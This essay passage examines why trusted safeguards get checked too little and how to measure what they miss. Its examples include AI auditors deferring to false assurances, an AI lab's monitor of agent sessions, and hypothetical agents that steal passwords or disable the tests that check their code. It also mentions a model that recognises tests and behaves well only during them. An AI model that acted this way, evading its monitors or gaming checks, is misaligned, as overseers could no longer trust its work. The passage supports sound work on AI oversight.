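The models seem to have accepted false assurances mainly because they did not check them. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Difficulty may explain some of the gap, because it is harder to establish that a check is missing from code than to find one that is there. But neither the effort of checking nor a lack of access can explain most of it, since the model had the code and could usually check the claims correctly when asked.

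This resembles the way people rely on a silent alarm, but it doesn't show that a good record makes AI auditors careless, because the models had no experience with the tool. The standard prompt strongly recommended the tool, describing its analysis as "exact for this function's code". One variant called the tool "sometimes wrong" and also had the model audit the code once before seeing the notes. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances by only five points. We therefore can't tell how much of the deference came from the tool's reputation.

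### Which remedies helped

Instructions did not reliably improve detection. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not change the assurance's effect.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first compared every note with the code, then carried out the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Removing the contradicted notes instead had helped less in an earlier comparison. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The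 method also doubles the number of model calls.

### Does an AI checker remove the problem or copy it?

An AI checker can avoid some of the weaknesses of human review, because it doesn't get bored after half an hour and can examine every case instead of a sample. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used AI agents to audit its tasks and left engineers to settle the results, which makes a large review more affordable than having six engineers read everything.

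But *Trusting the Tool* suggests that AI auditors share the human tendency that matters most for a trusted safeguard, which is to investigate warnings but accept reassurances. If an AI auditor reads a report that an evaluation has passed all its checks, it may repeat the conclusion without testing it. A manager would then have two documents based on the same evidence.

Using another company's model may help less than one would hope. Six of the seven new models, which came from four suppliers, followed false assurances more than false alarms. A lab that gives every audit to one model also risks missing the same problems in all of them, whereas a group of engineers will overlook different things.

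A lab can test AI auditors thousands of times before relying on them, an advantage they have over people. It can give them reports it knows are false and count how many they accept. The lab would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and use examples it had not used to write the instructions. Otherwise it could trust a remedy like the one whose 18-point gain in the first test mostly disappeared in the second.

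## Is it a mistake to check a reliable safeguard less often?

Checking a reliable safeguard less often is reasonable up to a point. If it rarely fails, most checks find nothing wrong, and the money and attention they take might do more good elsewhere. A short calculation gives the best interval between tests, but it needs a measured failure rate, and a reputation for reliability is a poor substitute for one.

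### How often would an ideal observer look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way the word "complacency" blames operators. They also proposed that operators should be judged complacent only if they look at the automation less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer with several jobs will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails.

The standard is fair but hard to apply, because someone has to work out what the optimal observer would do. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

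This is surprising, since rarer failures would seem to justify checking less often. A likely explanation is that the model requires the observer to catch every failure before a deadline. If a faulty gauge gives the observer ten seconds to respond, the observer must look at least once every ten seconds to catch every fault, whether two faults are coming or seven. If the model works this way, the result would change once the observer could accept an occasional miss in return for fewer looks.

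Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this does not fit complacency, presumably because complacency should get worse as people get used to good automation. The argument has some force, but practice could have made people more efficient even while their trust was growing. If the best strategy does not depend on reliability, as the model implies, the automation's good record was no reason to monitor it less in that task.

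In other tasks, checking less is the better policy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when an AI was confident. Even so, the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters follows the same logic. However, these results concern checks on individual answers. Someone still has to check periodically whether the AI is usually right when it is confident.

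### Why people prepare so little for rare events

In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) offer a general explanation of why sensible people neglect unlikely dangers. They ask why so few people were ready for the global financial crisis or the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people decide in advance what they will do in normal times and in a rare emergency, but they can think through only a limited amount, so attention to one leaves less for the other.

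Each extra unit of thought about a situation removes the same proportion of the remaining error, so thought is most useful where the expected loss, multiplied by the probability of the situation, is largest. People therefore shift their attention until these weighted losses are equal, unless one situation matters so little that they give it no thought. If an emergency is a hundredth as likely as normal times, people will accept an expected loss from bad decisions in the emergency that is a hundred times as large as in normal times.

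In one of Mackowiak and Wiederholt's numerical examples, an emergency has a 1% probability. Planning removes 99% of people's uncertainty about what to do in normal times, but only 1% of their uncertainty about what to do in the emergency. Experience of normal times helps in an emergency only if the two call for similar actions. They think that running a nuclear plant efficiently teaches little about what to do when a tsunami has disabled its cooling system.

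Inattention can also spread from one company to another. Managers may get less blame for a failure when other companies are failing too, so each has less reason to prepare if the others have not. If this effect is strong enough, everyone in Mackowiak and Wiederholt's model ignores the emergency. They suggest that this helps explain why Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, was so unprepared. They offer the case as an illustration and do not test their explanation against what Tepco's managers thought at the time.

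Choices that are sensible for each person may still be bad for everyone together. Mackowiak and Wiederholt compare people's choices with those of a planner who could redirect everyone's attention but not increase it. They find that the planner might want people to pay more attention to the rare event, the same amount or less. This depends on how other people's average action changes the benefit a person gets from acting, and on how that average affects people directly. When the two effects cancel out, a law requiring nuclear companies to plan for a tsunami would not make people better off.

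That last result holds only if limited attention is the sole source of inefficiency. A company that does not pay for all the harm it causes also has a financial reason to prepare too little, and the test-interval calculation shows roughly how much difference this makes.

### How to calculate the best interval

Engineers have long calculated how often to test equipment whose failures are hidden. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, sought the testing interval that would give military systems the most readiness for the money. The simplest version requires only four quantities.

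Suppose a safeguard fails silently λ times a year on average, and staff test it every T years at a cost of c per test. They carry out 1/T tests a year, so testing costs c/T. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The safeguard is therefore down for a fraction λT/2 of the time, as long as failures are rare compared with tests. If people need it d times a year, and each occasion on which it is down costs them L, the expected loss is λTdL/2 a year. The total yearly cost is:

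c/T + λTdL/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of testing but increases the expected loss. To find the lowest total, we set the derivative with respect to T, which is −c/T² + λdL/2, equal to zero. The best interval is then:

T* = √(2c/(λdL))

At this interval, the yearly cost of testing equals the expected yearly loss. *Failure Finding Intervals*, RCM Handbook's guide for maintenance engineers, uses the same four inputs. *Shock model*, a course page from the Norwegian university NTNU, adds the cost of repairs.

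Suppose a plant has a fire-suppression system that costs $20,000 to test. The plant needs the system twice a year, and each fire that breaks out while it is down costs $5 million. If the system fails on average once in five years (λ = 0.2), the plant minimizes its total cost by testing it every 52 days. Testing and expected losses then cost about $141,000 each per year, or $283,000 in total.

Now suppose a better system fails only once in 50 years (λ = 0.02). The best interval rises to 163 days and the yearly cost falls to $89,000. Testing the better system less than a third as often is not neglect in this case, because that system is still down for only 0.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the worse one.

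Because of the square root, a safeguard that is ten times as reliable justifies a testing interval only about three times as long. If the plant tested the better system a tenth as often as the worse one, it would pay about $156,000 a year instead of $89,000.

More detailed models lead to similar conclusions. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, studied an emergency generator that wears out with age, where the power fails six times a year on average. Each check cost $3, each repair $30, and each power cut with a dead generator $150. When the generator's average time to failure rose from 1,200 to 4,000 hours, the best interval between checks rose from 480 to 914 hours. When a power cut with a dead generator cost $350 instead, the best intervals were 241 and 503 hours.

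Nakagawa also found that the cheapest policy is sometimes never to check. This happens when the loss is not much greater than the combined cost of a check and a repair. It is then cheaper to wait for the next power cut to show that the generator has failed, which may be sensible if the generator powers a garden light but not if it powers a hospital.

A company that bears only part of the loss will wait too long between checks, even if it calculates correctly. If the plant's owner pays a quarter of the $5 million and its neighbours pay the rest, the owner's best interval is 103 days instead of 52. The owner's yearly cost falls to $141,000, but the total cost rises from $283,000 to $354,000.

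### When the reputation is wrong

The case for checking less often depends on an accurate estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the system fails once every five years, but the managers believe, because of its reputation, that it fails only once every 50, so they test it every 163 days.

| Actual failures per year | Failures per year the managers expect | Test interval | Time down | Actual yearly cost |
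|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 52 days | 1.4% | $283,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 163 days | 0.4% | $89,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 163 days | 4.5% | $492,000 |

The managers' expected cost is more than five times the $89,000 a year they think they are paying. They can expect a fire while the system is down about once in 11 years, compared with once in 35 years if they tested at the right interval. They could easily go several years without such a fire, spend less on tests than a more careful plant, and conclude that they had been right.

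Small errors in the estimated failure rate add little to the cost. If the managers underestimate the rate by half, the yearly cost is only about 6% above the minimum, while a tenfold error raises it by 74%. The managers don't need to know the rate exactly, but they may not be able to tell from a safeguard's reputation whether it fails once in five years or once in 50.

Overestimating the failure rate tenfold would cost just as much. The managers would test every 16 days and spend most of the $492,000 on tests they did not need. But frequent tests that keep finding a working system would give them evidence that they can test less. Managers who test too seldom learn of their mistake more slowly, perhaps when the system fails in a fire.

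Another reason not to test too often is that tests can do harm, such as when an inspector forgets to switch a safeguard back on. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* found that the best interval gets longer as such mistakes become more likely. If one test in a hundred left the fire-suppression system disabled until the next test, the added loss would be about $100,000 a year at almost any interval, so improving the test procedure would save more than improving the schedule.

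### When the failure rate changes

A safeguard's failure rate may have been low when it was measured but have risen since. If the fire-suppression system used to fail once in 50 years but now fails once in five because its valves have aged, a plant that still checks it every 163 days pays the same $492,000 as one that relied on a false reputation.

A schedule can allow for gradual change by varying the frequency of checks over time, as in the method described in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*. In the simple formula, if the failure rate rises fourfold, the frequency of testing doubles.

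Sudden changes are harder to schedule for, because failures may depend on events rather than time. An evaluation of an AI model could work for a year and stop working on the day the developers release a new model. If that happened ten days after a test, a 163-day schedule would leave the fault in place for another 153 days. CrowdStrike's faulty template similarly worked until an update used its last field in a new way. For failures like these, testing after each change helps more than shortening the interval between tests.

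*Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation*, a Swedish report on nuclear power plants, urges close study of uncertainty in failure data because the usual method assumes that the time a component is out of action depends on how often staff test it. If the component usually breaks at the moment it is put to use, more frequent tests will do less good than the method predicts.

### When the checks have stopped

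Tests are often the only way to learn how often a safeguard fails, so cutting them can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a plant has ten identical alarms and tests them regularly for two years, finding and repairing four failures. That is four failures in 20 alarm-years, or 0.2 a year for each alarm. The plant then stops testing for two years, so it finds no further failures. The log now contains four failures in 40 alarm-years, which is half the earlier rate.

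The failure rate has not changed, and about three of the ten alarms have probably stopped working, but a manager who relies on the log would halve the estimated failure rate and lengthen the test interval by about 40%. If testing remains rare, the estimate may keep falling, and each fall seems to justify testing even less often.

The manager should count only the periods that ended with a test that could have revealed a failure, so the two quiet years would add nothing to the record. Even a properly kept record can be consistent with a wide range of failure rates, and estimating what a safeguard has missed is a separate problem. When nobody knows the probability of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

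### When the loss has no clear limit

The formula also needs a figure for the loss. If a fire cost $500 million instead of $5 million, the best interval would fall from 52 days to about five. At $50 billion, it would be about 12 hours. When nobody knows how bad the worst case might be, the calculated interval depends mostly on a guess about events that have never happened.

It may be better to decide how much risk is tolerable and work out from that how often to check the safeguard. The RCM Handbook gives a formula for this, based on the share of time people are willing to be without protection. Nakagawa likewise calculates the longest interval between checks that keeps the chance that a generator won't work during a power cut below a chosen limit. Neither method requires putting a price on the disaster, although someone still has to choose the limit.

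Suppose the plant wants no more than a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire while the suppression system is down. If the system fails once in five years, staff would have to test it about every two days, at a cost of $4 million a year. Adding a backup would be far cheaper. By NTNU's formula, if either system could put out the fire alone and the two failed independently, testing them every 71 days would meet the target. But if a tenth of failures disabled both at once, staff would have to test them about every 17 days. The more weaknesses the backup shares with the original, the less it justifies reducing the testing.

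### When someone is trying to get through

The formula assumes that the need for a safeguard does not depend on whether it is working. This holds for fires, but attackers may wait for a security control to fail. An attacker who keeps probing a network is more likely to strike when a control is down, so the control's average downtime understates the risk.

Suppose a security control has the same failure rate and potential loss as the fire-suppression system, but an attacker exploits every failure as soon as it happens. The expected loss is then λL, or $1 million a year, and testing every 52 days barely reduces it. If the attacker needs 30 days to discover each failure, about 42% of failures still lead to a successful attack if the company tests every 52 days, but none do if it tests at least every 30 days. The company should therefore try to find failures before an attacker does, instead of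 balancing the cost of tests against average losses.

People who know the schedule can also behave well only when a test is due, so regulators sometimes inspect at random. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) found in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that this is the best policy when the main purpose is to give a company an incentive to maintain quality. Random timing is less useful against an AI model that can recognise a test, because the model can behave well during the test without knowing the date in advance.

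## How much does a record without known failures prove?

The formula for the best test interval requires a failure rate, which people often take from the safeguard's record. Suppose an AI lab's monitor reads the logs of 1,000,000 agent sessions in one year and flags 2,000. Staff review these and find that 400 were harmful. Nobody has reported a harmful session that the monitor missed.

The lab can work out from these figures that 80% of the flags were false alarms, but not the detection rate, because nobody has read the other 998,000 sessions. If none of those was harmful, the monitor caught every harmful session. If 3,600 were, it caught one in ten, and the lab's records would look the same.

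### No failures or no search?

"No known failures" can mean that none occurred or that nobody looked. Medical reviewers face the same ambiguity when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Voluntary reports can't replace a search for failures, because their number depends on who has a reason to report. Marais and Leveson write in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that reports of near-collisions tripled when the US Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported them, then fell sixfold when the agency withdrew the promise. The number of actual near-collisions is unlikely to have changed that much. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, for similar reasons, guidance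 for drug regulators advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

U.S. Bank stopped a test that was finding suspicious transactions its monitoring had missed. From at least 2009, the bank capped the number of alerts that its anti-money-laundering software could produce. Staff tested the caps by investigating a sample of transactions that fell just outside them. In the year to November 2011, on average, half the sampled transactions led the bank to file a report of suspicious activity, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing and kept the caps. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that a later review of six months of transactions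 produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports of suspicious activity.

The bank knew that the caps were hiding suspicious activity, and kept them so that it could employ fewer investigators. Trust in the software therefore does not explain this decision. But a false reputation may have helped keep the caps in place. When new managers took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them.

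### How the record improves itself

Like the plant that stopped testing its ten alarms, a lab that reads fewer unflagged sessions will find fewer misses, which seems to justify reading fewer still. Suppose the monitor misses 998 harmful sessions a year, and staff read a random 3,000 of that year's unflagged sessions. They will find three misses on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. If the lab cuts the sample to 300, they will find none in about three years out of four. If managers cite those clean years to cut the sample to 30, staff will find none 97% of the time, even though the monitor still misses 998 harmful sessions a year.

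Marais and Leveson describe a similar loop in organisations that run hazardous systems. Close oversight reduces accidents until people stop believing they can happen. Oversight then looks like an unnecessary expense, so managers cut training and inspections. The risk rises, but accidents take time to follow, so the reduced oversight appears to be enough at first. This loop eventually corrects itself because accidents are visible and people respond to them. But a monitor's misses may never become visible, in which case nothing forces the lab to resume its checks.

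One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. After the Shuttle's test flights succeeded, NASA had declared it operational and reduced or reorganised several of the agency's safety and quality organisations. The commission that investigated the accident said the apparent reason was a belief that "routine" flights would need less safety and quality work. This is fairly good evidence that a clean record reduced scrutiny, although the commission inferred the motive, and the record was the Shuttle's own rather than a safety measure's.

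*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) turns a similar account into a simulation. In the simulation, as failures become rare, the regulator trusts the operator more and accepts weaker protection against disasters. Safety standards also stop changing, even as people use the equipment in new ways. Bhardwaj and Akkermans assumed these links, so the simulation can show that the links could together produce a disaster, but not how often they do.

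The loop can also send checks to the wrong places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) models software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers can discover crime only where they go, so the software may keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken this effect but don't remove it. Similarly, staff who review only flagged sessions will keep finding the kinds of harm that the monitor already recognises. Complaints from users would help, but only with harms that users notice.

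### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied the problem of missing reviews for decades. Doctors may need a biopsy to find out for certain whether a patient has cancer, but they mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening results are abnormal. A researcher who counts only patients with biopsies therefore includes most of the cancers that the screening test caught and few of those it missed, which makes the test's detection rate look too high. This is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the original statistical treatment of it in 1983.

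*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

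Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight biopsies after normal scans found cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among the 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a detection rate of 57%.

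The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Doctors who order a biopsy after a normal scan often have another reason to worry about the patient, so cancer may have been more common among the 40 than in the rest of their group. In that case, the correction would make the scan look worse than it is.

The corrected detection rate is also unreliable when researchers find few misses. If they had found one cancer in the 40 biopsies instead of five, the corrected rate would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected rate of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

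Researchers can easily overlook verification bias. Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the investigators had not recognised, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

The best solution is to check people for the disease whatever their test result. A large American trial did this for the PSA blood test by also offering biopsies to men with normal readings. Doctors found prostate cancer in about 7% of men with the lowest readings and 27% of those just below the usual cut-off. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) concluded that no cut-off could both catch most cancers and avoid most false alarms. Ordinary practice could not have shown this, because doctors did not usually order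 biopsies for men with normal readings.

### The same problem in machine learning

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described a closely related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is a judge who decides whether to release defendants on bail. We can see whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them, so we can't easily tell whether an algorithm would have decided better. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other areas where past decisions determine which outcomes people see, including lending, financial auditing and social media moderation.

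The lab is better off than the judge in one respect, because it has kept the logs of its unflagged sessions and can still read them. But if the monitor stops the sessions it flags, staff may never know whether the agent would have done harm, which makes false alarms harder to count.

Selective labels can also mislead a lab that is choosing a new monitor. If the lab tests candidates on the 2,000 sessions that staff have reviewed, a monitor that catches all 400 harmful sessions will score 100%, even if it misses every kind of harm that the old monitor misses. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem with verification bias and describes earlier research showing that testing medical algorithms only on patients with known outcomes can badly distort estimates of their accuracy.

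### The rule of three

Once the lab has read some unflagged sessions and found nothing, it can put a limit on the number of misses. Suppose that n independent trials each have the same probability p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death can rule out a death rate much above 1%, but not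 one of 0.5%.

The lab's staff now read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions, and all are clean. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged sessions could still be harmful, which would mean about 998 misses among the 998,000. The monitor caught 400, so its detection rate could be as low as 400 out of 1,398, or 29%.

| Misses found in the sample of 3,000 | Estimated misses in total | Estimated detection rate | Lowest plausible rate |
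|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 1 | 333 | 55% | 20% |
| 2 | 665 | 38% | 16% |

One harmful session in the sample would lower the estimated detection rate from 100% to 55%, much as one cancer changed the estimates in Cronin and Vickers's example. A sample of this size with no harmful sessions therefore can't show whether a monitor is excellent or poor.

The true rate may well be higher than the lowest plausible rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. A lab that put 998 misses into the formula for test intervals might test far too often. The paper recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what people already know, and updating it with the data.

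The choice of prior matters a lot when the data contain no failures. After a clean sample of 3,000, two standard priors meant to be neutral give average estimates of 332 and 166 misses, or detection rates of 55% and 71%. The lab could get a better prior from tests of similar monitors. But if it based the prior on the monitor's reputation, it would be counting the old, unchecked record as evidence.

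### What counts as a trial

The rule of three requires independent trials, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. If staff pick each session at random, the sample meets this condition even when many sessions are alike. But if they pick 100 customers and read 30 nearly identical sessions from each, the 3,000 sessions provide evidence closer to that of 100 trials. The upper bound on harmful sessions would then rise from 0.1% to 3%, and the detection rate could be as low as 1.3%.

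A trial also counts only if it could have revealed a failure, which CrowdStrike's four successful updates could not. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and a light indicated that it had, so the operator left the backup closed. The first valve had not opened, and there was an explosion. The light indicated only that power had reached the valve, so it would have come on whether or not the valve worked. Marais and Leveson add that the backup had made the engineers so confident that they saw no need to examine the wiring.

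Reading a session is a weak test if the reviewer may not recognise harm. If reviewers notice only half the harmful sessions they read, 3,000 reviews that find no harm provide about as much evidence as 1,500 perfect ones, and the lowest plausible detection rate falls to 17%. The lab can measure how often reviewers miss harm by hiding known harmful sessions in the sample, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

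Even a perfect sample describes only the sessions staff drew it from. Last year's results may not hold next year if the lab releases a new model, gives its agents new tools or attracts users who try to evade the monitor. The statistical bound does not include this uncertainty, so someone has to judge whether conditions are still similar enough for the bound to apply.

NASA has been trying to decide when past inspections justify doing fewer. *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*, from ASNT, a professional society for inspectors, explains that inspecting spacecraft parts for hidden flaws adds cost and delay. NASA developed a way to estimate the risk of dropping inspections from historical data, and set out to identify the minimum data a project would need before it could ask to drop them. The method covers one class of metal parts, which should make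 past parts a better guide to future ones.

### Why random samples have to be so large

Suppose the lab wants to show that the monitor catches at least 90% of harmful sessions. It caught 400, so to meet that rate it can have missed no more than 44, or about one in every 22,500 unflagged sessions. By the rule of three, staff would have to read about 67,000 unflagged sessions and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work, compared with 250 hours for the sample of 3,000.

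The lab might still fail to prove its point, because even a good monitor occasionally misses something. If the true detection rate were 95%, there would be about 21 misses, and a sample of 67,000 would have only a 24% chance of containing none of them. To be fairly sure of passing, the lab would need a larger sample and a rule that allowed for a few misses.

Staff could find misses faster by reading sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold for flagging. U.S. Bank's tests worked this way, which helps explain why so many of the sampled transactions were suspicious. But the bank could not have assumed that half of all its unflagged transactions were suspicious too. A clean result near the threshold also wouldn't rule out misses elsewhere, because the monitor may give its lowest scores to a kind of harm it can't detect, and staff who read only the borderline sessions would never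 see it.

### What 29 planted tests show

Planted tests are much more efficient because staff know in advance that the cases are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of such cases has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. If a monitor catches all 29, the lab can therefore be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like those planted, after 29 tests instead of 67,000 reviews.

NASA uses the same number for inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that inspectors must show with 95% confidence that they can detect 90% of flaws of a given size. One approved method requires at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of that size. Inspectors also examine specimens without flaws to measure false alarms.

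The result applies to one flaw size, and the artificial flaws must resemble natural ones. A machine-cut notch may produce a different signal from a crack that grew under stress, so engineers may have to adjust the results. Koshti and colleagues also report that inspectors perform worse in practice than in these demonstrations, because no test can represent every condition they will meet.

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. When they test a diagnostic method on people already known to be sick or healthy, the cases tend to be more clear-cut than those doctors see in practice, according to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*. An AI lab could make the same mistake by planting 29 sessions in which an agent announces that it is about to steal a password. The monitor might catch all of them and still miss an agent that copied the password without comment.

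Staff can make planted cases more realistic, but they can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose the monitor is good at detecting data theft, and all 400 harmful sessions it caught were data thefts. In another 600 sessions, agents quietly disabled the tests that check their code, and the monitor missed every one, so its true detection rate is 40%. If staff plant only data thefts, the monitor will probably catch them all, whether there are 29 or 290, and its reputation will grow each time.

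A random sample can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant in a test. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, they have about a five in six chance of finding at least one of the 600. They can then write planted tests based on it, measure how often the monitor catches that kind of harm, and repeat those tests after every change to the monitor.

Random samples also help the lab interpret its results on planted cases. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of planted data thefts and 50% of planted cases in which an agent disables its tests. Its overall detection rate for real harm is then close to 95% if most of that harm is data theft, but close to 50% if most of it is disabled tests. The lab can estimate the mix from random samples but not from flagged sessions, which contain too few of the cases that the monitor is bad at catching.

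A random sample would probably miss a rarer harm. If agents had disabled their tests in 30 sessions instead of 600, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 9% chance of including one of them. Planted tests would be the practical way to check for rare harms, but they can only check for harms that someone has already thought of.

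## How do hazardous industries schedule tests of safeguards that rarely fail?

When a safeguard isn't needed that day, nothing forces anyone to run a planted test or any other check on it, so hazardous industries schedule tests in advance. Some allow longer intervals between tests for safeguards with good records. Two accidents show the kind of failure these tests have to find. On a cruise ship in 1995, officers trusted a navigation system that had lost its signal. At a British fuel depot in 2005, staff depended on a switch that no longer worked, even though they had little faith in it.

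### Seventeen miles off course

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an accident that followed a GPS failure. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, after the navigator had tested the instruments and found them in "perfect" condition. About an hour later, the GPS antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. The display showed codes for this, but none of the officers noticed them. The next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, none of whom were hurt. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were.

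Several safeguards could have revealed the error. A second system, Loran-C, used signals from stations on land and had the right position, but the officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they used the GPS coordinates, so the chart showed the same error. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero metres, the setting for harbours. The usual setting of three metres might have given 40 minutes' warning.

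Another alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The alarm had sounded during earlier GPS failures, which gave the officers some reason to trust it, but those failures were of a different kind. The NTSB concluded that the officers relied on this alarm instead of checking the receiver. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 about treating a backup as the primary safeguard in this way.

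The NTSB also concluded that the officers "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS made a second source unnecessary. This is an inference, but testimony supports it. The second officer said he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS position. The chief officer said he saw no need to identify a buoy by eye because the displays indicated that it was the right one. He also said he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice that evening and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to believe given how far off course the ship was.

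The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a reputation for reliability reduced scrutiny, though trust doesn't explain everything. The depth alarm's setting looks like a simple oversight. The second officer told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, and the company had trained its officers poorly on the automated system.

### The switch at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official report on the causes, the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded just after six o'clock, injuring more than 40 people.

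Staff tested the switch by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit. They were then supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped lower. The contractors apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it. After a test, the lever could therefore stay in the disabling position or fall into it, leaving the tank unprotected even though the alarm circuit had passed. According to the Joint Research Centre, the tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, could not be checked at all, so the new design made testing possible but also introduced a new way for the switch to fail.

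Buncefield is poor evidence that a good reputation reduced scrutiny, because staff had no confidence in the switch, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little over three months, and one supervisor had asked for a backup switch. The Competent Authority blames misunderstanding, heavy workloads and weak management.

The company's directors may have scrutinized the site less because they trusted it. Auditors checked whether safety systems existed, not whether they worked, and the board, which met twice a year, had "unjustified confidence" in the site. A safeguard that its users distrust can thus still have a good reputation among directors, which matters if the directors set the budget for checking it.

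### Proof testing

Engineers call a periodic search for hidden failures a proof test. The main international standards for automatic safety systems are IEC 61508, which covers industry in general, and IEC 61511, which covers plants such as refineries. Both distinguish failures that the equipment detects itself from dangerous hidden ones. For example, staff discover that a shutdown valve has rusted open only by trying to close it.

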